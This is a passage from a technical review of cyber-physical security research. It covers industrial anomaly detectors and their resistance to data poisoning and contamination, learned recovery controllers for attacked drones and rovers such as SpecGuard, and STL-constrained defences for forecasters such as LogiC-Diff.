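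The method assumes that residuals follow a normal distribution, which was slightly wrong on WADI, and a severe change of operating mode may cause false alarms. Sixty readings are too few to determine a full covariance matrix for WADI's 127 channels, so the software adds a small constant to keep the calculation stable. The evaluation included no attacker who adapted to the equation. The Kalman filter corrects its estimate with every reading, including false ones, so an attacker who changed the readings slowly enough could probably make the estimate follow them.

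### Detection at three false alarms a day

A wider comparison raises further doubts about neural detectors. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested 11 detectors on the simulated Tennessee Eastman chemical process and on recordings from a real sodium test loop with 143 channels, adding the same kinds of artificial disturbance to both. In the main test, the hypothetical attacker understood the physics and kept every channel within its allowed range, but did not respond to the detector. Each detector's threshold allowed false alarms on 0.1% of normal readings, or about three a day at one decision every 30 seconds.

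The table gives the share of disturbed readings that the best detector of each type flagged. The classical detectors were statistical methods such as principal component analysis (PCA), and the neural ones were an autoencoder and an LSTM.

| Disturbance | Classical, real plant | Neural, real plant | Classical, simulator | Neural, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related channels moved together | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
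| Small changes like an operator's | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Slow drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Induced flow oscillation | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Replay of earlier readings | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On the real plant, the best neural result across all nine disturbances was 0.12, while classical detectors reached 1.00 on seven of them. The neural detectors missed nearly all readings falsified in ways that preserve the physical relations between channels (first row), and no detector of any type caught replay attacks.

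The comparison favours the classical detectors in some respects. Blakely tested four classical detectors and only two neural ones, which gave the classical group more chances to produce a good result, and did not tune the networks. The plant was also in a steady state for 96.4% of the labelled segments. Blakely expects the ranking to reverse in plants that often start up, shut down or change products, because a fixed linear model fits them badly.

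### Corrupting what the detector learns

When operators retrain a detector to follow drift, an attacker can also poison the training data. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) considered an attacker who controls some sensors and knows everything about an autoencoder and its retraining schedule. The controller and the detector receive the same false readings, and retraining uses only data that raised no alarm, so the attacker has to corrupt the model gradually without being detected. On SWaT, the autoencoder resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks, and Kravchik and Shabtai suggested that such detectors may be harder to poison than image or malware classifiers.

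A follow-up under the same assumptions, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020), nevertheless reported effective poisoning on both artificial and real industrial data. The two results suggest that physical constraints make poisoning difficult but not impossible.

The risk grows when several plants train one detector together. In federated learning, each plant trains on its own recordings and shares only the resulting model changes, so nobody else can inspect the data. Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, gave an attacker control of three out of ten participants. Under simple averaging, recall on the attacks the attacker wanted to hide fell by 11.7 percentage points. This kind of poisoning did not lower overall F1, so an operator who monitored only that score would not have noticed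 the problem.

The defence checks each participant's training data against physical rules, such as a tank's water balance, and rejects the data if more than 1% of the rows break a rule. When an attacker who knew the rules altered the poisoned data to fit them, the attack did about 55% less damage because the alterations distorted the poison. One altered batch, for example, contained a flow of −62 m³ an hour. Rejecting the batches that still failed the check brought the total reduction in damage to 78% (95% confidence interval 57% to 97%), but 38 of the 60 altered batches passed.

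The protection depends on what a plant measures. Nine rules covered 20 of SWaT's 35 attacks, but seven rules on WADI covered only 3 of 14, and HAI had no suitable relations. The 78% figure is somewhat optimistic because the team loosened its criteria for finding rules after an earlier set of five missed SWaT's ten-hour attack. With those five rules, rejecting data added no significant benefit. The ten "plants" were all slices of a single SWaT recording.

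### Eleven detectors trained on contaminated data

Training data can also contain attacks by accident, for example when someone mislabels an old recording. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) compares how well 11 detectors work on SWaT when the training data is contaminated. The assumed attacker can change the training data and knows the general design of the detection system, but cannot change the data used to set thresholds or to test.

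The normal training data was contaminated in three ways. Random injection adds attack readings chosen at random. Similarity-targeted injection adds the attack readings closest to the plant's average normal state. Feature noise slightly alters some normal readings. The contamination amounted to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training data, where 1% is about 2,800 readings.

The table gives each detector's F1 after clean training and its largest fall across the 12 combinations of method and amount.

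| Detector | Basis of the anomaly score | Clean F1 | Largest fall | Lowest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | How quickly random splits separate a reading from the rest | 0.733 | 0.000 | 0.733 |
| HBOS | How rare each value is on its own channel | 0.771 | 0.007 | 0.764 |
| PCA | Error after rebuilding from a few linear combinations | 0.813 | 0.045 | 0.768 |
| SVM | Position relative to a boundary around normal data | 0.814 | 0.068 | 0.746 |
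| MCD | Distance from the centre, allowing for correlations | 0.726 | 0.126 | 0.600 |
| CBLOF | Distance from clusters of readings | 0.754 | 0.182 | 0.572 |
| Autoencoder (neural) | Error after rebuilding one set of readings | 0.867 | 0.302 | 0.565 |
| LSTM autoencoder (neural) | Error after rebuilding a sequence of 30 | 0.881 | 0.442 | 0.439 |
| KNN | Distance to the fifth-nearest training reading | 0.848 | 0.648 | 0.200 |
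| LOF | Density compared with nearby training readings | 0.876 | 0.660 | 0.216 |
| ABOD | Angles to nearby training readings | 0.874 | 0.674 | 0.200 |

Scores fell furthest for the three detectors that compare a reading with its nearest neighbours, to about 0.22, the same as flagging everything. Once attack readings are in the training data, a new attack has close neighbours and looks ordinary. Random injection of only 1% reduced LOF's score from 0.876 to 0.398. PCA and the other stable methods depend more on the overall pattern of the data, which a few thousand unusual readings hardly change.

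The plain autoencoder declined gradually as contamination increased, while the LSTM version dropped to about 0.44 with 1% random injection. Both had beaten PCA by more than 0.05 on clean data but ended well below it. Feature noise barely affected any detector, though the test was mild because the noise was only 15% of each channel's usual standard deviation.

Three simpler methods lost far more than the two neural networks, so these results do not support the claim that neural models are especially brittle. But six of the nine other detectors lost less than either network, so the networks' advantage on clean data is a poor guide to how they would perform after contamination. Detectors that withstand this crude contamination may not withstand a skilled attacker. Ozbek and colleagues cite earlier research in which deliberate poisoning distorted PCA detectors.

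Unequal tuning makes the exact ranking uncertain. The team tried 426 configurations of the autoencoder and 216 of the LSTM, and chose the final ones partly by how well they withstood similarity-targeted contamination. Of the other detectors, it tuned only PCA and the SVM. Despite this advantage over most of the other detectors, the networks ranked in the middle.

For every detector except the LSTM, the team split the readings at random, so an injected attack reading could come from the second before a test reading. This particularly harms methods based on nearest neighbours and probably exaggerates their drop in performance. The LSTM's data stayed in time order, but its injected readings came from the whole attack recording, possibly including the half used to test it. The LSTM also classified sequences rather than single readings, so its F1 is hard to compare with the others.

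### Testing against an attacker who responds

An attacker can revise an attack after seeing the defence, and AI agents can now automate part of that work. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security*, Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents rewrite attack and defence programs for a simulated car and a simulated humanoid robot over eight generations. In the third generation, a new defence got the car to its goal in all five runs. In the fourth, an attacker exploited the condition under which that defence switched itself off, and the car crashed. Overall, the car reached its goal in 18 of 40 runs and the robot in 25 of 120. Defences that worked in one generation often failed against later attacks, although each experiment followed only one series of revisions.

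Tests on recorded attacks don't show how well a detector works against an attacker who adapts to it. For a fair comparison, testers would develop a separate attack against each detector, using the same time and computing power, because a disguise designed for an autoencoder reveals little about how well GeCo or PCA would resist attack. Each attacker would have the same knowledge and control the same sensors. Testers would also have to specify whether the plant's controllers receive the false readings too, because an attack is much harder to hide if they do.

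Each detector should get the same amount of tuning and the same limit on false alarms. Training and test data should come from different periods, and no single attack should span both. Some poisoning tests should also corrupt the data used to set the threshold, because an operator cannot be sure that any recording is clean.

The most useful result would be how much physical damage an attacker can do before the detector raises an alarm, reported separately for each type of attack because averages can hide a complete failure. In Blakely's tests, a detector based on changes between readings separated four kinds of disturbance from normal operation perfectly, but did no better than chance when the falsified readings differed from the true ones by a constant amount. Defenders should then be able to revise their detectors, and researchers should rerun every earlier attack after each revision, in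 case the new version misses one that an earlier version caught.

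## Whether learned recovery respects a vehicle's safety limits

After a detector raises an alarm, a recovery controller must keep the vehicle from crashing. But drones and rovers also have written limits, such as a minimum altitude or a geofence, and a controller that prevents a crash may break them. Dash and colleagues showed this in two demonstrations, then built SpecGuard, a recovery controller that learns from the limits.

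Both demonstrations used a simulated drone flying a circular route at an altitude of 30 m. It had to stay inside a geofence, within an operating boundary of 10 m and above 25 m. It used the Learn-to-Recover policy for recovery.

In the first demonstration, false GPS signals began ten seconds into the flight. The policy prevented a crash, but the drone left both its operating boundary and the geofence. In the second, an attack on the gyroscope made the drone nosedive. The policy again prevented a crash, but the drone fell to 15 m and kept flying there, 10 m below its minimum altitude.

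According to Dash and colleagues, earlier recovery methods pursue narrow goals, such as avoiding an immediate crash or returning to a set point. Those goals don't include the safety limits, so training rewards a policy for holding a drone steady at 15 m even if that breaks a limit. The autopilot software stores the limits and the ordinary controller normally enforces them, but the recovery policy never learned to. Dash and colleagues add that giving the policy an extra input showing when the drone has broken a limit would not be enough, because nothing would make its commands depend on that input.

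*Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones (2025)* describes a related weakness in methods that steer towards a safe target after an alarm. Planners have to choose that target before the mission, so these methods adapt poorly to unforeseen conditions.

### Writing the limits down

Dash and colleagues wrote 12 limits for drones in signal temporal logic (STL), seven of which also apply to rovers. They based them on settings in two autopilots, PX4 and ArduPilot. Four of the drone's limits are, in simplified notation:

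G(distance to obstacle > 5)

G(deviation from route < 10)

G(altitude > 10)

F[t₁, t₂](distance to waypoint < 5)

Other limits cover flying speed, take-off, landing and the geofence. For each limit, an engineer chooses "always" or "eventually", a condition and a value, then finds the autopilot function that calculates the relevant quantity. PX4, for example, already has a function for the distance to obstacles. The engineer does this by hand only once for each new limit or vehicle, but the controller also needs more training whenever the limits change.

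Whoever translates the limits also has to decide when each one applies, because "always above 10 m", read literally, is false before the drone has taken off.

### From formulas to graded rewards

The simplest way to teach these limits is a yes/no reward, which gives 1 point for each limit the drone meets and 0 for each it breaks. But a drone 4.9 m from a wall scores the same as one about to hit it, so the learner gets no information about whether the drone is moving in the right direction.

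SpecGuard uses graded rewards instead. For a distance d to the nearest obstacle and a limit of 5 m, the reward is

2 / (1 + e^(−k(d − 5))) − 1, if d is below 5

1, if d is above 5

The constant k sets how steeply the reward changes. With k = 1 and the drone 3 m from the obstacle, the reward is 2 / (1 + e²) − 1, or about −0.76. It is −0.96 at 1 m and −0.05 at 4.9 m, then jumps to 1 beyond 5 m. The drone loses about one point as soon as it crosses the 5 m limit, and more as it gets closer to the obstacle.

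The reward for staying within 10 m of the route has a different shape:

1 / (1 + e^(k(deviation − 10))), if the deviation is below 10

0, if it is above 10

With k = 1, a drone on its route scores almost 1, and one 8 m off scores 0.88. The score is 0 beyond 10 m, so this term does not reward a drone for returning from 40 m off course to 20 m.

Dash and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward in simulated flights without attacks, running 500 missions for each version of the controller. Controllers trained with yes/no rewards broke limits in about 25% of cases, while those trained with graded rewards, which also measure how close the drone is to breaking a limit, broke none. Specifying the right limits was therefore not enough to ensure compliance, even with accurate sensors.

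Turning a formula into a reward can introduce mistakes. As printed in the paper, the formula meant to keep landing speed at or below 0.5 m/s rewards only faster landings, and the one meant to keep takeoff speed at or above 2 m/s rewards only slower takeoffs. The two formulas were probably swapped in print, since the trained controllers broke no limits when not under attack, but an engineer who copied them as printed would train a drone to land too hard.

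### How one limit can outweigh another

At each step, SpecGuard adds up the rewards for all the limits, which lets the controller make sensible compromises between them. Suppose a drone can either stay 8 m from its route and pass 3 m from a crane, or swing 12 m from its route and pass 6 m from the crane. With k = 1, the first option scores 0.88 − 0.76 = 0.12 and the second scores 0 + 1 = 1. The controller therefore learns to cross the route boundary to avoid the crane, as most operators would want.

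Dash and colleagues write that their rewards make the policy prioritize the most critical limit. Simply adding the rewards does not ensure that priority. In the invented example below, the drone can either pass too close to the crane or cross its boundary and exceed its maximum altitude.

| Option | Obstacle | Boundary | Maximum altitude | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass 4.5 m from the crane, within both other limits | −0.24 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.75 |
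| Pass 6 m from the crane, outside both other limits | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Passing too close to the crane now gives the better sum, because two less important limits together outweigh the one that prevents a collision. Engineers could give the obstacle a larger weight, but they would have to choose it without knowing every conflict the drone will meet. SpecGuard therefore learns to comply with its limits but cannot guarantee that it will.

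STL, by contrast, uses the smallest satisfaction margin, so success on one limit cannot make up for failure on another. If the table used the smallest value instead of the sum, the first option would score −0.24 and the second 0, and the drone would keep its distance from the crane. But only the worst limit would then affect the score, so the learner would get less information from it. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), a method for teams of robots, uses smooth approximations of the minimum and maximum so that training can calculate how each action changes the margin. It also treats the requirement as a constraint on learning.

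Requirements that extend over time cause a further problem, because two drones in the same place may deserve different rewards if only one has visited its waypoint. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) gives the learner a record of which parts of a requirement remain, along with clocks for the deadlines. Its policies met their requirements more often than policies that learned from margins alone, but they are still not guaranteed to meet them.

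### Training against a simulated attacker

SpecGuard first learns to fly the vehicle within its safety limits when all sensors are accurate. It takes the vehicle's position, velocity, acceleration and orientation as input and outputs a movement forwards, backwards, left, right, up or down, which the autopilot converts into motor commands.

Training then adds a second learner, the *attack agent*, which chooses which sensor to attack, how large a false offset to add and how long the attack lasts. Its reward is higher for attacks that disrupt the mission, stay hidden or come at a difficult moment, such as when the vehicle is among obstacles. The two learners' rewards are zero-sum, and they train in turns until neither improves much further.

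This contest would be impractical on its own, because a GPS attack can shift the apparent position by up to 50 m on each axis and the learner would have to train against a huge range of errors. Dash and colleagues therefore shrink the errors first, using state reconstruction from their earlier system, DeLorean. It replaces only the attacked sensor's readings with estimates based on data stored before the alarm.

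Over ten simulated missions, the reconstructed position had a mean squared error of 3.25, compared with 10.33 for a denoising network and 18.91 for the autopilot's usual method of combining sensor readings. If the unit is square metres, the typical error is about 1.8 m. With an error that size, a drone whose estimated altitude is 1 m above the minimum could actually be below it.

SpecGuard has two versions, one that controls the vehicle all the time and one that takes over only after an alarm. The alarm-triggered version trained in about 5 hours instead of 20, brought vehicles back within their limits three times as fast and broke slightly fewer limits under attack. The results below are for that version.

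### How often SpecGuard broke its limits

The tests covered more than 18,000 missions in ten simulated settings, from suburban streets to a factory floor. Dash and colleagues designed each attack to make the vehicle break a limit. The *violation rate* is the share of these intended violations that happened, and it was 100% without protection. A mission counted as a *recovery* if the vehicle came within 5 m of its final waypoint without crashing or stalling.

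Under overt attacks, SpecGuard had a violation rate of 13.5% and recovered in 92.1% of missions. The five earlier methods had violation rates between 66.8% and 79.1% and recovered in 37.5% to 46% of missions. Their failed recoveries ended in a collision 81% of the time for DeLorean and UnRocker, and over 90% of the time for the other three. SpecGuard had no collisions, even when it failed to recover.

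The next table gives the results under stealthy attacks, with 1,200 missions for each method.

| Method | Violation rate | Missions recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Learn-to-Recover | 90% | 17% |
| UnRocker | 86% | 17% |
| Software sensors | 81% | 35% |
| PID-Piper | 70% | 40% |
| DeLorean | 69.5% | 43% |
| SpecGuard | 14.8% | 90.4% |

Learn-to-Recover and UnRocker did worst because their designs ignore brief disturbances in the readings and so cannot distinguish a small falsification from noise. SpecGuard did almost as well as it had under overt attacks.

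A mission can count as recovered even if the vehicle broke a safety limit on the way. SpecGuard's recovery and violation rates under overt attack add up to more than 100%, so if each mission had one intended violation, at least 5.6% of missions must have counted as recovered despite a violation.

In other cases, SpecGuard kept the vehicle clear of obstacles but failed the mission. One drone avoided two obstacles near its destination and landed 7 m from the target. A rover stopped 8.2 m short for the same reason. Dash and colleagues suggest showing the controller better routes for such cases, but an operator might well prefer these failures to a collision.

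They also report that SpecGuard never broke the three limits they consider critical: collisions, the operating boundary and the geofence. The collision result seems to count only actual collisions, not every approach within 5 m. The paper gives "avoid collisions" and "maintain distance from obstacles" the same formula, a distance above 5 m. Yet when a drone came too close to a building without hitting it, in a test in unfamiliar surroundings, they counted this only as a breach of the distance limit.

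In that test, a controller trained in suburbs and moved to a district of high-rise buildings had a violation rate of 14.6% under overt attacks and 16.7% under stealthy ones. A controller trained in the high-rise district and moved to suburbs had rates of 12.1% and 14.8%, and some drones broke altitude limits as they flew around trees. The change of setting made little difference, which is evidence against the policy having only memorised its training scenes.

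Dash and colleagues removed parts of SpecGuard one at a time to see which mattered, flying 1,200 missions with each reduced version. The violation rate was 60.4% when the ordinary controller replaced the learned policy but state reconstruction remained, and 67.9% when the learned policy had been trained without state reconstruction. The first result is the better evidence for learning, because the ordinary controller is supposed to enforce the limits and was working from repaired readings. They attribute the controller's failure to its tendency to overreact during attacks.

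The final SpecGuard experiments used a real drone and a real rover, each for 20 missions, half with overt and half with stealthy attacks. The drone had a 10% violation rate and recovered in 90% of missions, while the rover had a 5% violation rate and always recovered. Neither collided with anything. In one comparison, the rover without SpecGuard hit an obstacle five seconds after an attack on its gyroscope began, but with SpecGuard it kept almost straight. The controller used about 15% more processor time on the drone and delayed missions by 6% to 7% on both vehicles.

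The real-vehicle results cover so few missions that they are only a first check. Even after 40 missions without a collision, the true collision rate could be as high as about 7%.

### Reasons for caution

The team added every attack as an offset in software, rather than transmitting false GPS signals or directing sound at a gyroscope. This is normal practice in the field and makes attacks repeatable, but a physical attack can fail, affect neighbouring sensors or produce an irregular signal that the training did not include.

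SpecGuard's design assumes that the attacker can reach only one type of sensor. When Dash and colleagues attacked the GPS and gyroscope together in 600 missions, the violation rate rose to 24%. They argue that such attacks are difficult against a moving vehicle, but the increase shows that the controller depends on having enough healthy sensors. The test attacks came from earlier studies, so they were not adapted to the finished controller, as a determined attacker's would be.

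The comparison with earlier methods should be read with some caution because SpecGuard's developers ran all the tests and chose the limits. PID-Piper and DeLorean had success rates of 83% and 93% in their own evaluations, but neither exceeded 46% here. Both came from the same laboratory as SpecGuard, so faulty copies are unlikely to explain the drop. The new settings, which had buildings, trees and power lines, were probably much harder. Methods that never received the limits were also bound to break more of them. Dash and colleagues have published their code and videos, so other researchers can check the comparison.

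A fairer test would have compared SpecGuard with a conventional controller behind a shield that blocks unsafe commands. Dash and colleagues dismiss shields and other existing safe-learning methods because these rely on correct sensor readings, but a shield could use the same reconstructed readings that SpecGuard relies on. Without this comparison, it is unclear from the results whether a learned policy keeps the vehicle within its safety limits better than a shielded conventional controller.

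SpecGuard also depends on the alarm, because a missed attack never activates it and a late alarm can leave false states in its stored data. If the diagnosis is wrong, SpecGuard replaces a healthy sensor and keeps the falsified one. The team took the detector from PID-Piper and the diagnosis from DeLorean, and did not measure the errors of either in these tests. False alarms seem less of a concern, because SpecGuard broke no limits when the team deliberately triggered them in the flights without attacks.

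### Later controllers without written limits

The same laboratory's next controller, ARMOR, does not need an alarm, but its reward has no term for a geofence or minimum altitude. Dash and colleagues did not compare ARMOR with SpecGuard, so ARMOR's low crash rate is little evidence of whether it would have stayed above 25 m.

*ASGARD* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) keeps this form of reward but addresses a different threat, in which the attacker overwrites the controller's commands in memory before they reach the motors. Even a policy that has learned every limit offers no protection against this attack, because the drone does not carry out the policy's commands. ASGARD adds a small neural network, the *monitor*, between the policy and the motors. The monitor receives each command, the state the drone should reach next and a summary of the recent flight, then outputs a corrected command.

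In simulation, ASGARD completed 95% of missions without a crash when the attacker altered one type of command, while ARMOR completed about 50% and crashed in 36.5%. When the attacker altered all four types at once, ASGARD completed 67% and crashed in 10%, while ARMOR crashed every time. Salehi and Pattabiraman tested one simulated drone. They say the monitor shortens the time in which an attacker can tamper with a command but does not eliminate it. Their crash rate includes flights that left the simulator's permitted volume, but they did not test limits an operator had written for a particular mission.

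So the newer controllers handle more kinds of attack, but nobody has shown that they respect a vehicle's limits better than SpecGuard does.

### Enforcing a boundary when one reading is false

Another approach enforces the safety limit outside the learned controller, using a shield designed to work despite false readings. *Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a drone's readings should be consistent with one another and with its recent movements. If at most one reading is false, the software can leave out each reading in turn and calculate which positions would fit the rest. It then allows only commands that are safe for every position that remains plausible.

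As a simplified example, suppose the boundary is at 3 m and two position readings put the drone at 2.8 m and 1.0 m. If its recent movements don't show which reading is right, the filter lets the drone advance by at most 0.2 m. An ordinary shield that used the lower reading would allow 2 m.

The team tested the secure filter in simulation and on a real quadcopter, which had to stay within 3 m of the centre on each axis. With an ordinary shield, the quadcopter left this area when the attacker froze a position reading, scaled it down or shifted it by 1.5 m, but random noise did not push it out. After the team switched on the secure filter, the quadcopter returned and stayed inside, although the shift attack made its route more cautious. The filter started only after each attack had begun, so these flights show that it can bring the quadcopter back after a violation, but not that it can keep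 the quadcopter inside throughout an attack.

Tan and colleagues prove that the drone stays safe as long as a suitable command exists at every step. They cannot generally verify that condition, and when it fails, their software commands the drone to stop moving. The proof also requires a linear model of the drone, a known bound on sensor noise and no more than one false reading out of eight. In the flights with the real drone, the second set of readings was an exact copy of the first, so the test did not include the differences between independent sensors. Even so, their method provides a kind of protection that SpecGuard lacks, and it does not depend on an alarm.

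Guarantees also differ in whether they allow temporary violations. *A Unified Framework for Attack-Resilient CLF-CBF Quadratic Programs for Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems* (2026) proves that a system returns to its safe region within a finite time and then stays there, provided the attack signal grows no faster than exponentially. Until then, the system may leave the region by a bounded amount. Briefly crossing a geofence may be acceptable, but briefly dropping below the altitude that keeps a drone above power lines is not. Both would violate an "always" requirement in STL.

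Some violations are unavoidable once an attack begins. *A Scalable Design Approach to Resilient Architectures for Interconnected Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) notes that a system at the edge of its safe region cannot be guaranteed to stay inside it, so the system has to keep some distance from the edge before an attack. The drone that fell to 15 m had started only 5 m above its limit. Whether any controller could have kept it above that limit depends on how fast it was falling and how soon the alarm came.

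### Acting on a doubtful alarm

Andersson and Dán (2026) address the dependence on a correct alarm in *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks*. Their method, LASE-AD, gives each sensor a probability of being under attack and updates it at every step, instead of assuming every alarm is correct.

A simplified case shows how this works. Suppose a sensor has a 10% chance of being under attack, and the detector catches 70% of attacks and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. After one alarm, the probability is

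(0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.61

If the next step also triggers an alarm, the probability rises to 0.96; otherwise it falls to 0.33. One false alarm therefore need not disable a healthy sensor. The full method also accounts for the fact that alarms tend to come in runs and that one estimated quantity may depend on several sensors. If a cart's position is estimated from both a wheel encoder and a camera, an alarm about the position raises suspicion of both. A further alarm about the velocity, which is estimated using the encoder but not the camera, suggests that the encoder is at fault.

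When the probabilities remain unclear, LASE-AD can make a small test movement. It predicts the readings both for a suspect sensor that is working correctly and for one that is compromised, then chooses the command for which the two predictions differ most. The command must be safe in both cases. Once a sensor looks compromised, the software recalculates the state from stored data without that sensor and continues with the others.

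Andersson and Dán tested this on a simulated cart that balances a pole, with a wheel encoder, a camera and a motion sensor. They ran each scenario 50 times, for ten seconds per run, and counted a run as a failure if the pole fell. In the longer attacks, all five comparison methods failed every time, including one that ignored all sensors after an alarm and received perfect information about when the attack ended. LASE-AD failed much less often, and the version with test movements did best when the attacker targeted several sensors. The pole never fell with either version when there was no attack.

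This approach is promising when an alarm is wrong or uncertain, but not when an attack raises no alarm. The probabilities change mainly in response to alarms, and in the experiments the software made its test movements only when a sensor's probability was between 0.50 and 0.59. An attacker who stays below the detector's threshold might never raise enough suspicion to trigger them. The method also needs a model of the machine and known false-alarm rates. Its safety condition applies to the expected state, so an individual run may still break a limit. Nobody has yet combined LASE-AD with SpecGuard or flown it on a drone.

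### Three hundred flights without a violation

Researchers would need about 300 consecutive missions without a violation to show with 95% confidence that a controller breaks its limits in fewer than 1% of attacked missions. SpecGuard had about three violations in 40 missions on real vehicles and a violation rate of roughly one in seven in simulation, so the present design would almost certainly fail such a test.

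The more useful experiment would compare ways of reducing that rate. An independent team could fly the same drone with SpecGuard alone, with SpecGuard behind a secure safety filter, and with an ordinary controller behind the same filter. All three setups would receive the same reconstructed readings and the same limits. External cameras would record the drone's true position, because sensors under attack cannot show whether it has broken a limit.

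The tests should include false signals transmitted in a shielded hall, attacks on pairs of sensors, and sensor offsets that grow slowly. The team should also delay some alarms, suppress others and make a few name the wrong sensor, then report results for each case separately. For every limit, they would record how often the drone broke it, by how much and for how long, because a drone 10 cm below its minimum altitude and one 10 m below it count equally in a single violation rate.

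If the ordinary controller behind the filter stayed within the limits as well as SpecGuard and completed as many missions, there would be little reason to use an uninterpretable policy for recovery. SpecGuard would be worth using if it completed more missions behind the filter without breaking more limits. The filter would then enforce the limits, and the learned policy would only have to find a good route within them.

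## Whether writing specifications into a model makes it comply

SpecGuard turns safety limits into rewards, so nothing enforces them on its policy after training. LogiC-Diff, published in September 2026, also uses STL requirements while the model is running. It protects a forecaster, a network that predicts the next few readings from the most recent ones, and does not fly or steer anything itself.

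Forecasts affect safety because machines act on them. *STLnet*, a 2020 paper by Ma, Gao and colleagues on an earlier system of this kind, gives the example of a power plant that predicts energy use over the next few days to decide how much to generate. If an attacker falsifies the recent readings, the forecast is wrong and the plant generates the wrong amount.

### From a false reading to a repaired forecast

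LogiC-Diff starts with *projection*, which replaces the incoming signal with the one that meets the requirements with the smallest sum of absolute changes. Under the requirement "always at least 10 m", the altitude trace 14, 12, 9 becomes 14, 12, 10, a total change of 1 m. For an "eventually" requirement, projection changes only the reading that is closest to meeting it. If a drone must come within 5 m of a waypoint, the distances 20, 9, 7 become 20, 9, 5.

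Projection makes a signal meet the requirement but does not guarantee that it is accurate. If the drone was really at 13 m and an attacker lowered the last reading to 9 m, projection would raise the reading to 10 m, which meets the requirement but is still 3 m too low. Projection also does not change a false reading that already complies, such as the sinking drone's 20.1 m.

The next step uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove random noise from data. LogiC-Diff adds a little noise to the received readings and gives the network the noisy version together with the projected one. The network estimates the noise, and the software computes

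estimate = received signal + c × (noise added − noise estimated)

The constant c depends on how much noise the software adds, and is about 0.15 at the team's settings. If the network recovered the added noise exactly, it would return the received signal, including the false readings. Training therefore penalises the distance between the estimate and the clean signal, so the network learns to remove the attacker's changes as well.

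LogiC-Diff then blends the two repairs:

repaired signal = α × estimate + (1 − α) × projection

Training sets α to a value between 0 and 1. If the diffusion estimate for the last altitude is 12.5 m and α is 0.8 (both invented values), the blend is 0.8 × 12.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 12 m, which is closer to the true 13 m than the 10 m from projection alone.

The forecaster predicts from the repaired readings, and LogiC-Diff projects, reconstructs and blends that prediction too. The last blend can make the prediction violate the requirement again after projection has corrected it. For example, if the forecast is 9 m, the projection 10 m, the reconstruction 9.2 m and α is 0.5, the final forecast is 9.6 m, which is too low.

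### Results on city traffic and aircraft

The main dataset contains hourly traffic and air-quality readings from the Los Angeles area for 2024 and 2025. The forecaster reads 24 hours of seven channels, including traffic flow, speed and four pollutants, and predicts the next six hours. The second dataset, ALFA, comes from 47 flights of an uncrewed fixed-wing aircraft. For ALFA, the forecaster reads six seconds of data and predicts the next 1.5 seconds. The evaluation used more than a hundred requirements, with numerical limits taken from attack-free data.

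The team added all the attacks in software. False data injection shifted each reading by a random amount of up to one standard deviation. Dropout set 20 of the 24 readings on every channel to zero. Replay copied the first 12 hours of each window over the last 12.

Each cell in the table gives the mean squared error on the Los Angeles data, then the share of requirements that the forecasts met. The error is measured with every channel scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The table includes two standard versions of adversarial training, which here means training on attacked inputs. DiffPure removes noise with a diffusion model that does not use the requirements.

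| Method | No attack | False data | Dropout | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.154, 87.5% | 0.197, 84.2% | 0.469, 77.3% | 0.538, 80.5% |
| STL penalties in training | 0.164, 88.1% | 0.207, 84.3% | 0.470, 77.2% | 0.551, 79.6% |
| Adversarial training (Madry) | 0.172, 87.1% | 0.175, 86.1% | 0.484, 78.2% | 0.459, 80.7% |
| Adversarial training (TRADES) | 0.200, 85.3% | 0.205, 85.1% | 0.489, 78.7% | 0.438, 80.8% |
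| DiffPure | 0.157, 87.3% | 0.186, 84.5% | 0.473, 77.4% | 0.525, 80.5% |
| LogiC-Diff | 0.155, 88.1% | 0.162, 87.9% | 0.246, 84.8% | 0.207, 88.5% |

LogiC-Diff made the most accurate forecasts under every attack. Under replay, its error was 0.207, compared with 0.438 for the best baseline, which reduced the typical error from about 0.66 standard deviations to 0.45. Most of the benefit came from repairing the readings. Removing the requirements from the input stage raised the error under dropout from 0.246 to 0.496, while removing them from the output stage raised it only to 0.250.

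The gains in compliance were smaller. PGD is an attack that uses the model's gradients to find the small input change that most increases the forecast error. Under PGD, the undefended forecaster met 83.1% of requirements and LogiC-Diff met 86.9%, with 95% confidence intervals of ±2.4 points. Even without an attack, LogiC-Diff broke about one requirement in eight. Some of those failures may be legitimate, because a perfect forecast would also break a requirement whenever the real traffic did.

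The attacks were also rather coarse. A 12-hour replay swaps day and night, which a model that has learned the daily traffic cycle should easily detect. Replaying the same hours from the previous day would be a harder test. None of the sensor attacks used a slowly growing offset, which is the hardest kind to detect.

Some of the later results depend on information that no defender would have. The team set the input limits separately for each test window, using that window's readings from before the attack, when testing attackers who knew about the projection step and attackers who altered only related channels. The repair therefore had rough information about the true values. The team acknowledges that this is an offline evaluation. It also set limits sample by sample for the aircraft data, where LogiC-Diff had the lowest error under six of eight attacks. Those results are therefore weak evidence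 that the method would protect a real aircraft.

### Requirements as a training signal

A requirement can act on a model at three points, and how strongly it enforces compliance depends on which one. The weakest approach encourages compliance only during training. This barely helped in LogiC-Diff's comparison. A forecaster trained with STL penalties met 83.4% of requirements under PGD attacks, against 83.1% for an undefended forecaster, and did slightly worse than the latter on both measures under replay attacks.

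That baseline follows STLnet, which had looked much better in its original tests. STLnet trains a network towards two targets at once:

loss = β × (distance from the true sequence) + (1 − β) × (distance from the nearest compliant sequence)

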